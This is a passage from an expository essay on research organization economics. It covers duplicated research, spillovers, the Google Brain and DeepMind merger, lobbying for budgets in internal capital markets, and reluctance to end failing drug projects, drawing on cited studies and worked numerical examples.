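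Drug companies run few parallel programs internally, according to data that Comanor and Scherer present. Most parallel research comes from different companies working on the same problem. Comanor and Scherer therefore worry that mergers between companies will remove useful duplication, and they criticize the US Federal Trade Commission for allowing two large mergers in 2009 without acting to protect competition in research. An organization that merges two of its own laboratories takes a similar risk if it then keeps only one approach to each problem.

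### Duplication that nobody chose, and replication

An organization that chooses to duplicate work can pick different methods, limit the number of teams, and stop the others when one succeeds. It can't do any of this if it doesn't know two units are working on the same thing.

Accidental duplication is common even when everyone picks projects at random. Scherer simulated research as darts thrown at a board with 100 cells, each holding a different payoff, where a second hit on the same cell was worth nothing. Out of 100 random throws, about 36 landed on a cell already hit. Researchers do not choose projects at random, and Scherer notes that a single organization which favours certain technical approaches will have more repeated hits.

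An unplanned second attempt may be as useful as one that headquarters planned, if the two units happen to use different methods. An executive who discovers the overlap should therefore compare the methods before cancelling either project. Duplication is most clearly wasteful when a unit tries something that another unit already knows will fail, or keeps working on a problem that another unit has solved.

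Replicating an experiment looks similar, but its purpose is to find out whether a reported result is right. Suppose a result has a 10% chance of being wrong, the organization would lose 200 by relying on a wrong result, and a repeat would catch the error 80% of the time. The repeat is worth 16, so it may well be worth doing at a cost of 10, even though the problem is supposedly solved. A successful replication gives people a reason to trust the first result, whereas a second success in the race between teams was worth nothing.

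Independence also matters for replication, because a team that reuses the original code will probably reproduce its bugs. The usual advice to share everything therefore does not quite apply to a unit checking another's work. Weapons laboratories that assess each other's designs face the same problem.

### What separated programs forgo

Separate teams also miss what they could have learned from each other. Economists call the gain one research program gets from another's knowledge a spillover, and some of the best data on spillovers comes from drug companies.

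Henderson and Cockburn (1993), in *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, used internal records on individual research programs at ten major drug companies. They found no evidence that making a program or a firm larger brought more than proportional returns. But programs benefited from belonging to a larger and more diverse research effort, because they could share fixed costs, use knowledge from other programs in the firm, and absorb more of what outsiders had discovered.

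The published version, *Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996), is more favourable to size, concluding that larger research efforts are more productive, partly through economies of scale and partly because a diverse set of projects captures knowledge spillovers. Both versions include the finding about diversity and spillovers, but they differ on scale.

These spillovers are part of what the first section called *M* − *S*, the loss that a boundary between units causes even without competition. But they are poor evidence for merging two teams that do the same thing, because the benefit came from having varied projects together. If anything, the study supports keeping different lines of research in close contact.

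Spillovers between competitors are harder to interpret. Henderson and Cockburn's 1993 paper suggested that they might raise productivity substantially. Furman, Kyle and colleagues (2005), in *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, found more mixed results for multinational drug companies in the 1980s. They matched more than 8 million records of scientific publications to areas of drug research and counted the important patents each company obtained in each area. Companies obtained more of these patents where public institutions within 35 miles of their laboratories published more relevant research, but fewer where other companies within that distance did. Both patterns also appeared for research worldwide but were strongest for nearby research.

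Furman and colleagues suggest that a rival's success may discourage others from competing or use up the best opportunities in a field. Using patents as the measure probably matters too, because only one company can patent a given discovery, so a company could learn a lot from its rivals and still end up with fewer patents. Sibling units don't usually have that problem, since the organization owns the patent whichever of them makes the discovery. But they do compete for credit, and a unit that withholds its results may affect its siblings more like a competing company than like a university.

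Furman and colleagues cite a study of 21 American drug companies in which those with more foreign laboratories appeared to be more productive, perhaps because the laboratories picked up local knowledge. A company that closed a distant laboratory to end the duplication could lose that knowledge too. But they also cite an old finding that communication between researchers falls with the square of the distance between them, which favours putting everyone in one place.

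### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google, and later its parent company Alphabet, had two leading AI laboratories for nine years. Jeff Dean, an early Google employee, co-founded Google Brain in 2011, and Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Brain was strong in the methods behind language models and developed the transformer, the design used by ChatGPT and most of its competitors. DeepMind was better known for AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

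The laboratories also worked differently. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), an essay by a researcher whom Google had laid off from Brain that January, describes Brain as bottom-up, with researchers choosing much of their own work, and DeepMind as top-down. This variety was useful while nobody knew which kind of AI research would succeed. Much of their work wasn't duplicated, since predicting protein structures and translating text are different problems.

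By the early 2020s, however, the work of Google Brain and DeepMind overlapped more. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Jeff Dean listed work on large language models at Brain, on multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) elsewhere in Brain and in Google Research, and on DeepMind's models, including Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean had written a one-page memo that said "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources", because Google had spread its computing power and its best people across separate projects. He proposed a single effort to train one multimodal model, which became Gemini.

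The interviewer also cited a former OpenAI executive who had later worked at Google. The executive's view was that OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project, while everyone at Google had a quota of compute. Dean somewhat agreed.

The formula at the start of this section treats each team's chance of success as fixed, but splitting the compute can lower everyone's chances, and this effect was probably important here. If an organization has 100 units of compute and a competitive model takes 80 to train, two teams with 50 each will both fail, however original their ideas are. Nelson's advice to duplicate research in the cheap early stages fits this case well, because several small experiments on model design are good insurance, while several full-scale training runs are very expensive insurance, especially when they all use roughly the same approach.

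Alphabet announced the merger on April 20, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that chief executive Sundar Pichai said one focused team with Google's computing resources would speed up progress considerably. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind, and Dean became chief scientist. The Next Web wrote that the two laboratories had become rivals, and quoted Pichai as saying that their first big joint project would be a series of powerful multimodal models. Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merger had given the company better ideas to build on and let it pool compute for one large effort.

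These explanations come from people who ordered or proposed the merger, so they are likely to make it look good. The Modern Descartes essay was much gloomier, predicting cancelled projects, departures and a clash of cultures that would wipe out any gain in efficiency. Its writer had just lost a job at Brain and had reasons to be pessimistic.

For a while the results looked good. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals in late 2025 and alarmed OpenAI. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the merger, because Google was also under far more pressure from competitors than before, and nobody can say what two separate laboratories would have produced under it.

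By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and several prominent researchers had left for competitors. That month Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations from California, and Dean left Google. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One of them said Google generally responds to a failing project with a huge reorganization and a reallocation of compute. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

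The merger combined the two budgets, but it did not end arguments over who was in charge or what the laboratory should work on. It also did nothing about rivalries between other parts of the company. The Information described a dispute over NotebookLM, a document-summarizing tool built by Google's experimental Labs unit. Staff in Workspace, the unit responsible for Gmail and Docs, argued that the tool conflicted with their own plans, and according to one person they tried to shut it down. These were product units with existing products to protect, so the dispute is weak evidence of how the merged researchers got on.

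The loss of insurance may have contributed to the delays. The engineers Nolan interviewed blamed them on Google not giving coding enough priority in 2025, when it was concentrating on search and on competing with ChatGPT. A second laboratory with its own compute might have prioritized coding. It might equally have made the same mistake, since it would have answered to the same chief executive and worried about the same competitors.

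## Lobbying headquarters for budget

After a merger like Google's, headquarters still has to divide one budget among the projects inside the merged laboratory. The best argument for letting it do so is that it can move money to better projects, which Stein calls winner-picking. If the last 10 units of one laboratory's budget produce output worth 12 units, and would produce output worth 20 at another, headquarters can gain 8 by moving them.

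Headquarters can move money to the better projects only if it knows roughly what each one is worth. Stein (1997) concluded that internal capital markets may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. That seems right for research, since a director with six projects in one field can compare them more easily than a conglomerate's chief executive can compare a mine with a software company. But laboratories in the same field are also the most likely to have overlapping charters, so the units that are easiest to compare may also have the most reason to compete.

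Headquarters also gets most of its information about a laboratory from the laboratory itself, which wants the money.

### Lobbying that changes nothing

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied what they called influence activities, people's efforts to sway their organization's decisions in their own favour. A laboratory head might pick the most flattering forecast, rehearse a presentation for weeks or cultivate the finance director. Some of this gives headquarters useful information, but the rest takes time away from research and may lead to bad decisions.

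Scharfstein and Stein describe a 1992 model by Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts in which headquarters invests as it should, and the only loss is the time and effort managers spend trying and failing to convince it not to shrink their divisions. Managers of divisions with poor prospects lobby the most, so a firm may be better off selling such a division.

Managers may keep lobbying headquarters even when it is never fooled, because it would undervalue the project of anyone who stopped exaggerating. Suppose that two laboratories each have a project worth 80, and headquarters knows that everyone exaggerates by a quarter. Headquarters correctly reads a claim of 100 as 80, so it would read an honest claim of 80 as 64. Both laboratories therefore spend weeks building a case for 100, and headquarters makes the same decision it would have made if both had told the truth. The wasted effort would not be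 visible in the budgets.

### How lobbying distorts the budget

Scharfstein and Stein wanted to explain how lobbying could cause bad investment as well as wasted time. Their model has a chief executive, two division managers and outside investors. In the first of two periods, each manager runs an existing division and splits a fixed amount of time between productive work and *rent-seeking*, which is effort that raises the manager's own reward without producing anything. In the second period, the chief executive allocates new capital between the divisions. She also has to persuade both managers to stay, because by then they know things that a replacement would not.

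Managers care about more than their pay. Each gets a private benefit from running a division, such as perks or the satisfaction of having an empire, and this benefit grows with the division's output. A manager stays if

*w* + *γ* × *θ* × *k*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

where *w* is the manager's cash pay, *I* the capital the division receives and *θ* its productivity. The division's output is *θ* × *k*(*I*), and each extra unit of capital adds less to it than the one before. The manager enjoys a small fraction *γ* of that output as private benefit. On the right, *g*(*r*) is what the manager could get elsewhere after spending an amount of time *r* on rent-seeking. Scharfstein and Stein call this the retention constraint.

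In the "resumé-polishing" version, the manager spends time becoming more visible outside the firm, for example by attending industry conventions and accepting needless speaking engagements, which improves the manager's outside offers. In the "scorched earth" version, the outside offers stay the same, but the manager makes the job harder for any successor, perhaps by hiding information or creating an opaque accounting system. The chief executive then has more to lose if the manager leaves, so the manager can bargain for more. A laboratory head could do the same by leaving important code undocumented, which would also make it harder for sibling units to use. The two versions give broadly similar results.

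Managers of weak divisions do more rent-seeking in this model, for two reasons. The manager of a productive division will get plenty of capital anyway, and enjoys running it so much that he or she could not credibly threaten to leave for a better outside offer. Time is also more valuable in a productive division, so its manager gives up more by spending it on self-promotion.

Scharfstein and Stein concede that their result would reverse if managers in thriving industries had a large enough advantage in getting outside offers, though they say these managers may still be too content to seek them. I expect this to matter in research, where a scientist in a fashionable field can often get a much better offer than one in a neglected field.

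### An example with two laboratories

In a simple example, two laboratories share a budget of 100. The weak laboratory produces 10 times the square root of its budget, and the strong one produces 20 times the square root of its own. Total output is highest, at 223.6, when the weak laboratory gets 20 and the strong one gets 80. Each laboratory's head gets a private benefit equal to a tenth of its output, or 4.5 at the weak laboratory and 17.9 at the strong one with this split.

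Either head could obtain an outside offer worth 6 by spending some time on résumé-polishing. That time would reduce current output by 10 at the weak laboratory and by 20 at the strong one. The head of the strong laboratory has no use for the offer. The head of the weak one loses 1 in private benefit now but gains 1.5 later, because the chief executive has to match the offer. (Assume that a replacement would produce 20 less, so she does want to match it.)

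She can pay the missing 1.5 in cash, or she can raise the weak laboratory's budget to 36, which lifts its output to 60 and its head's private benefit to 6. The strong laboratory's output then falls to 160, but its head still gets a benefit of 16 and stays.

| | Paying in cash | Paying in budget |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of the weak and strong laboratories | 20 and 80 | 36 and 64 |
| Total output | 223.6 | 220.0 |
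| Cost to the chief executive | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Cost to the investors | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The chief executive prefers to compensate a manager with extra budget rather than cash because she bears only a small part of the lost output. She too gets a private benefit equal to a tenth of output, so a loss of 3.6 reduces her benefit by about 0.4. In the simplest version of the model, she could have spent the cash on herself, for example on excess travel, so paying it to a manager costs her the full amount. If she bore the whole loss of output, she would move only about 3 units of budget and pay the rest in cash. The work lost to résumé-polishing is worth 10, more than the output lost to misallocation.

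Chief executives usually can't pocket what they save on salaries, but Scharfstein and Stein show that the argument also holds if the chief executive owns shares that she plans to sell soon, because lower salaries raise this year's profits while investors cannot see that she has misdirected the capital. In a public laboratory with fixed pay scales, a bigger budget may be the only thing a director can offer.

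The strong laboratory in the example subsidizes the weak one, which economists call "socialism" in internal capital markets. This happens only when the laboratories are unequal. If both are strong, neither head lobbies. If both are weak, both heads lobby, but the chief executive pays them in cash, because taking budget from either laboratory would make its head harder to keep.

When both divisions are middling, each manager may lobby only because the other does. A manager who expects the other division to get extra capital can expect less for their own, which makes an outside offer more attractive. Neither manager can safely stop lobbying alone, even though both managers, the chief executive and the investors would be better off if neither lobbied.

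### Do strong divisions subsidize weak ones?

Scharfstein and Stein cite several studies that found this pattern in diversified companies. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales compared company divisions with independent firms and found that diversified companies invested relatively more in weak lines of business and relatively less in strong ones. The misallocation was worst where the divisions' prospects differed most. Scharfstein found that investment followed opportunities more closely where top managers owned more of the company, as the model predicts.

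Judith Chevalier objected that divisions may differ from independent firms in ways the data do not capture. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered by following the same divisions before and after they left their parent companies, and found that a division's investment responded much less to its opportunities while it was inside the parent. But a later review, *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*, reports that self-selection can explain how diversified firms allocate resources, because firms with different and changing opportunities choose to diversify.

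Even a real subsidy need not come from lobbying. In the model by Rajan and colleagues, headquarters gives the weaker division extra capital to make it cooperate with the others. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, a survey by Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, many finance chiefs said their companies spread capital more evenly than financial criteria suggested. The reason that stood out was that people inside and outside the company draw conclusions from budgets. For example, if headquarters halved a laboratory's budget, its best researchers might leave because they expected it to close.

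### How common lobbying is

The same survey gives the most direct evidence on lobbying. In 2010 Hoang and colleagues sent it to the finance chiefs of 992 diversified companies in western Europe, and 115 completed it. Of those who answered the questions about division managers, 56% agreed that the managers tried to influence how headquarters allocated capital, and 14% disagreed. Agreement was 68% among finance chiefs who also said their managers preferred running large divisions, compared with 40% among the rest. Only 11% thought division managers would work harder if they ran independent companies, so laziness does not seem to be the problem.

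Nearly all the companies received detailed financial forecasts with their divisions' proposals, but 51% of the finance chiefs said that the forecasts were too optimistic, and only about a third considered them relatively reliable. The finance chiefs work at headquarters and may be quick to blame the divisions. People who have spent years on a project also often believe in it, so optimistic forecasts are not always lobbying.

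Headquarters can respond by relying less on what its units tell it. Wulf (2009), in *Influence and inefficiency in the internal capital market*, models a headquarters that receives private information, which managers can distort, and public information, which is imprecise but which they cannot distort. Under some conditions, headquarters does best by committing to underweight the private information and overweight the public information. This discourages distortion, but it also means ignoring some true information. A research director who distrusted laboratories' accounts of their own progress might fund them by publication counts, and so miss a promising project that had not yet led to a publication.

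Many companies in the survey used a similarly blunt rule. Fifty-three percent of finance chiefs considered it important to require projects to return more than the true cost of capital, to keep forecasts honest. This blocks some projects with exaggerated forecasts, but also modest projects whose managers told the truth.

### Do well-placed managers get more?

Researchers cannot easily observe lobbying, so most studies look at whether managers who are well placed to lobby get more money. McNeil and Smythe (2009), in *Division Manager Lobbying Power and the Allocation of Capital*, measured lobbying power by a manager's tenure, time in the position, seat on the board and status as a top executive. Managers with more lobbying power than their colleagues had an advantage in competing for capital. Companies where lobbying power was more unequal were also worth less relative to comparable businesses.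 Managers who owned shares seemed to lobby less.

Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets*, found a different result for large American companies. Board membership and seniority had no significant effect, but managers who knew the chief executive from a previous job, university or nonprofit organization received 9.2% more capital, or about $5.3 million a year. This was partly because they were more likely to run divisions that already had plenty of capital. Duchin and Sosyura separated this effect from favourable treatment in the job by studying cases where the chief executive changed and the division manager did not. Favourable treatment accounted for about twice as much of the extra capital as being appointed to capital-rich divisions did.

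The most detailed study, *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010), uses five years of internal accounts from one conglomerate to compare what its 20 business units planned to invest with what they did invest. Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85% of the time, which suggests that managers routinely asked for more than they needed.

During those years, headquarters received eight large cash windfalls from selling stakes in companies whose business was mostly unrelated to the units'. The units had not planned for this money, and it did not improve their investment opportunities. Investment nevertheless rose by about 40% on average in the quarters with windfalls, and more powerful and better-connected managers increased theirs by about 40% more than their peers. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that the powerful managers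 overinvested and that their units later performed worse. This makes it hard to argue that these managers got more money because they had better projects. However, the evidence comes from one company, and extra cash may loosen controls that work well enough when money is tight.

In multinationals, foreign subsidiaries also compete for mandates, the charters that headquarters gives them for particular products or technologies. Mudambi and Navarra found that subsidiaries with useful knowledge have bargaining power, which probably helps them win mandates too. A mandate may be worth more lobbying than a share of the budget, because one subsidiary gets all of it and may keep it for years. Headquarters could make mandates smaller or shorter, but shorter ones would mean more frequent contests.

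Local business culture may matter too. Graham, Harvey and Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and finance chiefs for *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms* (2011). Most companies considered a project's expected profit, but also the division manager's reputation and senior management's "gut feel". The executives reported that corporate politics was a more important criterion in other countries than in the United States.

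### When influence helps

Managers with influence may get more money because headquarters understands their projects better. Cremers, Huang and Sautner (2009), in *Internal Capital Markets and Corporate Politics in a Banking Group*, tested this in a group of 181 local banks that jointly owned their headquarters. Each bank had between one and ten votes at headquarters. The group had fixed the banks' votes and ownership shares decades earlier. Because the two did not match exactly, Cremers and colleagues could measure a bank's influence by its share of the votes relative to its share of ownership.

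More influential banks received more money from headquarters. A bank whose influence was one standard deviation higher received additional funds equal to about a third of what the median bank received, relative to its assets.

The banks' responses to changes in their own deposits are more revealing. If the managers of influential banks wanted to build empires, they would have used any rise in deposits to lend more. But if influence helped them explain their lending opportunities to headquarters, they would already have had the money for good loans, and extra deposits would have made little difference. Influential banks were less likely than others to increase lending when deposits rose, and less likely to cut it when deposits fell. The effect was stronger for banks far from headquarters and for business loans, which are harder to judge from a distance than mortgages.

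This is good evidence that influence can improve decisions. But the banks had identical products and prices, which probably made it harder to pass off a bad loan as a good one. The study also measured only votes, not the time managers spent lobbying. Duchin and Sosyura found that managers' ties to the chief executive were associated with better investment where headquarters knew little about the divisions, and with worse investment where the company had weak governance. Research laboratories know far more about their work than headquarters does, so a trusted laboratory head may be especially useful, provided somebody is watching for favouritism.

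*On the Value of Influence Activities for Capital Budgeting* (Laux, 2005) argues that lobbying can be useful even if it conveys no information in itself, as long as the manager finds it unpleasant. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or poor, and running it would give the manager a private benefit of 8 if it is good and 2 if it is poor. If getting approval takes meetings and paperwork unpleasant enough to offset a benefit of 5, the manager will lobby only for a good project. Headquarters can then approve any project the manager lobbies for.

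The manager also has a reason to find out whether the project is good, and that reason is strongest when there is a moderate amount of bureaucracy. With the cost of approval at 5, knowing is worth 1.5 to the manager, but it would be worth only 0.5 if approval cost 3 or 7. At 3, a manager who knew nothing would do nearly as well by always applying. Even good projects would leave the manager with little gain if approval cost 7.

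Two models differ on who lobbies. In Laux's model, managers of good projects lobby because they have the most to gain from approval. In Scharfstein and Stein's, managers of weak divisions lobby because they have the least to lose by neglecting their work. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the kind of lobbying. A good project makes it easier to face a demanding technical review, but not to attend a dinner with the research director.

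### Adding a layer of management

*Distributional conflict in organizations* (Inderst, Müller and Wärneryd, 2007) shows that adding layers of management can reduce lobbying, even though it creates more people to lobby. In one of its examples, a university can let professors apply directly for its research budget, or divide the budget among faculties first and have professors apply to their faculties.

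In the simplest form of their model, each professor's share of the money equals their share of the total lobbying. If 12 professors compete directly for a budget of 100, together they spend effort worth about 92. If the university instead puts them in three faculties of four, they spend effort worth 75 on lobbying within the faculties, because each professor is competing for a smaller sum. Competition between the faculties adds only about 4 if the professors do that lobbying themselves. They put little effort into it because they have to share any money they win for the faculty with three colleagues, and compete with those colleagues over the shares.

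The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because no real university wastes nearly its whole research budget this way. The effect also depends on who lobbies for the faculties. If three deans each valued a larger faculty budget as if it were their own money, their contest alone would cost about 67, and the extra layer would make matters much worse.

Dividing authority can also encourage people to trade favours. Scharfstein and Stein imagine a business school where one professor assigns teaching and another runs recruitment. The first gives the second a light teaching load, and in return gets to hire a favourite candidate. A department head who did both jobs would have nobody to trade with, but might know less about the candidates.

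### What drug companies pay their scientists for

*Resource Allocation Decisions under Imperfect Evaluation and Organizational Dynamics* (Schlapp, Oraiopoulos and Mak, 2014) compares how two drug companies, GlaxoSmithKline and Wyeth, rewarded research units that competed for money. When GlaxoSmithKline was formed in 2000, it set up six research centres for different areas of disease. Each presented its compounds to a central board, which decided whether to pay for the expensive later trials. Scientists and executives could earn large rewards for advancing compounds from their own centre, which raised fears of fierce competition between the centres. Wyeth instead based its scientists' bonuses on the whole research organization's performance, but worried that this failed to reward exceptional teams.

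Schlapp and colleagues modelled which approach works better when managers have to put effort into evaluating their projects and then report honestly what they found. In their model, tying pay to the whole firm's performance works better when even a careful evaluation is unreliable, and a strong emphasis on individual results works better when evaluations are precise. Early research is usually closer to the first case. In the European survey, 73% of finance chiefs considered it important to link managers' pay to the whole company's performance to keep forecasts honest, a larger share than for any other method.

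Competition from outside the organization may also help. Doerr, Marin and colleagues (2022) used the surge in Chinese competition to study American companies and found that tougher competition reduced managers' over-reporting of costs and improved the allocation of capital within firms.

### SmithKline Beecham's reform

SmithKline Beecham, one of the companies that became GlaxoSmithKline, had earlier tried to reduce lobbying by changing how project teams asked for money. Team leaders used to take a pitch up the hierarchy, revising it to satisfy each level of management. According to a lecture published by HSTalks, this took an enormous amount of time, and leaders chose whichever analysis showed their project in the best light. Schlapp and colleagues cite an executive who said that dishonest people can use figures to mislead.

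Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described the company's new process in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1998. As R&D Today summarizes it, every team had to present four options instead of one:

- continue the project as planned;
- do more, or go faster, with more money;
- do less with less money;
- close the project while keeping as much as possible of what the team had learned.

A leader who has to describe a sensible smaller version of a project can't easily claim that any cut would destroy it. The last option also makes a team think about how to stop, which people are often reluctant to do once a drug trial is under way.

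The company then separated valuing the options from choosing which to fund. Senior decision-makers first met to approve the list of options, so they could not complain later that a team had overlooked one. An independent team analysed all the projects in the same way, using decision trees, which set out the possible outcomes with their probabilities and values. At a second meeting the decision-makers debated these valuations until they accepted them. The analysts waited until then to recommend a combination of projects, which went to a third meeting for a decision.

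By the third meeting, a leader whose budget had been cut could no longer reopen the argument about what the project was worth. In the HSTalks lecture's example, a leader protests that a cut will cost the company $10 million in value. The decision-makers can agree and point out that the same money will produce $15 million elsewhere.

The process could not remove all lobbying, because project teams still knew the most about their own drugs and now had a reason to win over the analysts. But an analyst who values many projects by the same method has less reason than a project's leader to favour that project, and can spot an exaggerated estimate more easily by comparing it with comparable estimates for other drugs.

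R&D Today says that the new set of projects was projected to triple return on assets. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) cites a claimed increase of $2.6 billion in the expected value of the company's drug portfolio, from an effort that cost several million dollars.

Both figures are forecasts from the company's own account of its reform. Choosing the projects with the highest estimated value will almost inevitably raise the estimated value of the portfolio. It also tends to favor projects whose estimates are too high, so the true gain was probably smaller. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* itself says that it is very difficult to prove that good portfolio management improves financial results. It would take many years to learn how the chosen drugs had done, and even then nobody would know how the rejected ones would have done.

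## Reluctance to end one's own projects

Headquarters can move staff and money to a better project only if somebody stops a worse one. The people running a failing project usually know the most about it, but they also tend to lose the most when it ends, so the decision to stop it often comes late.

Rivalry between units can make people more reluctant to end their own projects, since the staff and money may go to a competing unit. Most of the evidence comes from drug companies and concerns reluctance in general, so how much rivalry adds to it must largely be inferred.

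### Cancer drugs at large and small companies

A new drug must pass three phases of human trials. Phase I usually tests its safety on fewer than 30 people. Phase II tests safety and effectiveness on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III repeats the test on up to several thousand, at several times the cost.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drug candidates that belonged to public companies and entered trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared mature companies, which had drugs on the market or close to it, with early-stage companies, which had none and usually only one or two candidates in development. Some early-stage companies were rich in cash, with $30 million or more.

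| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies | Early-stage companies rich in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies took more drugs into Phase II than the mature companies did, but their drugs did worse there. This pattern was strongest among the early-stage companies with plenty of cash, where only one of 31 Phase II candidates went on to Phase III. Those with little cash were more like the mature companies. They took 50.9% of their candidates into Phase II, and a quarter of those went on to Phase III.

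Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers are reluctant to give up their only viable drug, while managers with many drugs can drop a poor one and work on another. These results support letting headquarters choose among projects, although Scharfstein's earlier model with Stein showed how headquarters can misdirect capital.

The young companies' drugs were no more novel than those of the mature companies, and the few that reached the market sold less. In the first year after launch, sales averaged $12.7 million for seven drugs from early-stage companies and $99.7 million for 17 from mature ones. The data therefore do not support the idea that the young companies were taking bigger risks for bigger returns, which would have made their lower success rate sensible.

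Large companies may also be better at running trials, as an earlier study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira suggested, but inexperience does not easily explain why young companies with plenty of cash did so much worse than young companies without it. A stronger objection is that the groups are small, and companies with a lot of cash may differ from the others in ways nobody measured. The difference in tumour response is less certain than the other results. Among trials that began promptly, it was 4.4 percentage points and not statistically significant, though it widened to 5.9 points after adjustment for differences between the drugs.

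### When a manager continues

Guedj and Scharfstein explain the pattern with a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the next trial succeeds, *X* the value of the drug if it does, and *I* the cost of the trial. Let *A* be what the company can get for the compound if it stops now. The company should continue if

*p* × *X* − *I* ≥ *A*

The manager also gets a private benefit *b* from the project's continuing, and so continues if

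*p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

The private benefit *b* may come from skills that are useful only on this project, or from a job that would disappear if the company closed. It can also represent over-optimism, so *b* can be large even if the manager is not at all selfish. *Sunk‐Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (2022), an essay in a chemistry journal, argues that the optimism that helps scientists persist through setbacks also keeps them working on ideas that have little chance of success.

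Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of success, would be worth 200 if it succeeded, and needs a trial costing 30. Outside investors would contribute at most 20, the drug's expected payoff. A manager with less than 10 in cash cannot run the trial, however large *b* is, but one with 10 or more can run it without convincing anybody that the drug is worth the money. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore expected cash to make the problem worse.

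### When a sibling gets the resources

In a research organization, the staff, equipment and money that a stopped project releases are often worth more than the abandoned idea. *A* can stand for the value of those resources in their best other use. A unit may not care about all of that value if a sibling gets them. Let *f* be the fraction of *A* that the unit counts as its own gain. It then continues if

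*p* × *X* − *I* + *b* ≥ *f* × *A*

Guedj and Scharfstein did not study sibling units, so this version of the rule is an extrapolation from their model, and no data directly support it.

In this example, the same drug has *p* = 0.1, *X* = 200 and *I* = 30, the private benefit *b* is 12, and the released resources *A* are worth 5.

| Whose interest decides | Gain from continuing | Gain from stopping | Decision |
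|---|---|---|---|
| The organization's | 20 − 30 = −10 | 5 | Stop |
| A unit that keeps the released resources | −10 + 12 = 2 | 5 | Stop |
| A unit that loses them to a sibling | −10 + 12 = 2 | 0 | Continue |

The unit that would lose its resources continues its project, which leaves the organization 15 worse off than if the unit had stopped. Rivalry causes this loss, because the same unit with the same private benefit would have stopped if it could have kept its staff.

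The harm from rivalry depends on how much the released resources are worth. With these values, including 5 for the released resources, the organization should stop any project with less than a 17.5% chance of success. A unit that keeps its resources stops only below 11.5%, and a unit that loses them stops only below 9%. Most of the harm therefore comes from the private benefit, which leads units to continue poor projects whether or not they have a rival. If the released resources were worth 20, the three thresholds would be 25%, 19% and 9%, and rivalry would do more harm than the private benefit. So rivalry probably matters most when a unit holds something that others badly need, such as scarce equipment or computing power.

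The example also makes a fairly favorable assumption about the unit, that it treats the 30 spent on the trial as a cost to itself. If unspent trial money would also go to the sibling, the unit has less reason to save it. A unit might even count its sibling's gain as a loss, because a stronger sibling will be harder to compete with in the next budget.

Headquarters could let a unit that stops a project keep some of the resources it frees. In this example, the unit needs to keep a little over 40% of their value to prefer stopping. Suppose it keeps the resources for its own next project, which is worth 3, when its sibling could have used them to produce 5. The unit would still stop, since 3 is more than the 2 it gets from continuing. The organization would not get the best use of the resources, but it would gain 3 instead of losing 10 on the trial.

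### From small companies to research units

Applying the results for small drug companies to units inside an organization takes several premises, and some are safer than others.

One assumption is that people in the unit benefit personally from a particular project. This seems safe, because Guedj and Scharfstein expect the managers of individual projects in mature companies to benefit personally too, and a researcher's reputation can depend on a method as much as a founder's depends on a drug.

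The comparison with a one-drug company also requires that the unit have nothing comparable to move to. A team that exists to pursue a single idea meets this condition, but the head of a laboratory with ten projects can drop one and still have a laboratory. The comparison therefore fits small, specialized units best.

For this reluctance to arise, a unit must stand to lose resources by ending its project. The managers of a one-drug company may have to liquidate it if they end its project, whereas a unit loses its budget only if headquarters moves the money elsewhere. But headquarters must be willing to do that to pick winners. The more freely it moves money, the more a unit risks by admitting that a project has failed.

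The unit also needs enough money to continue a project without asking anyone, as the cash-rich companies did. A guaranteed budget reduces competition for money, and whether it creates the same problem depends on what headquarters guarantees. A unit that is guaranteed money for two years, whatever it works on, loses no funding by dropping a bad project. But if the money is tied to the project, the unit has a strong reason to keep it going until the two years are up.

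The most doubtful premise is that the unit itself decides whether to end a project. Guedj and Scharfstein think mature companies chose better because senior managers picked among many drugs and had no special attachment to any of them. Sibling units also have a headquarters above them, so the study could just as well be evidence that they will stop bad projects sooner than independent companies do. The conclusion that they will be slow to stop them follows only if headquarters lets its units decide, or relies on what they tell it.

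Both are common in research. There is also a hint in the data that an outsider with money and expertise is not enough. When they entered Phase I, 62.5% of the early-stage companies' candidates were in an alliance, typically with a large drug company that paid for trials in return for rights to the drug. These candidates were about as likely to move to Phase II as those a small company was developing alone.

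### Delays and personal commitment

Even large companies with many projects and a proper hierarchy find it hard to end a project. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, studied more than 11,000 drug projects at American companies, which had an average of 136 projects each. All the projects had completed Phase I or II and met that trial's goals, but the companies dropped 31% of them before the next phase.

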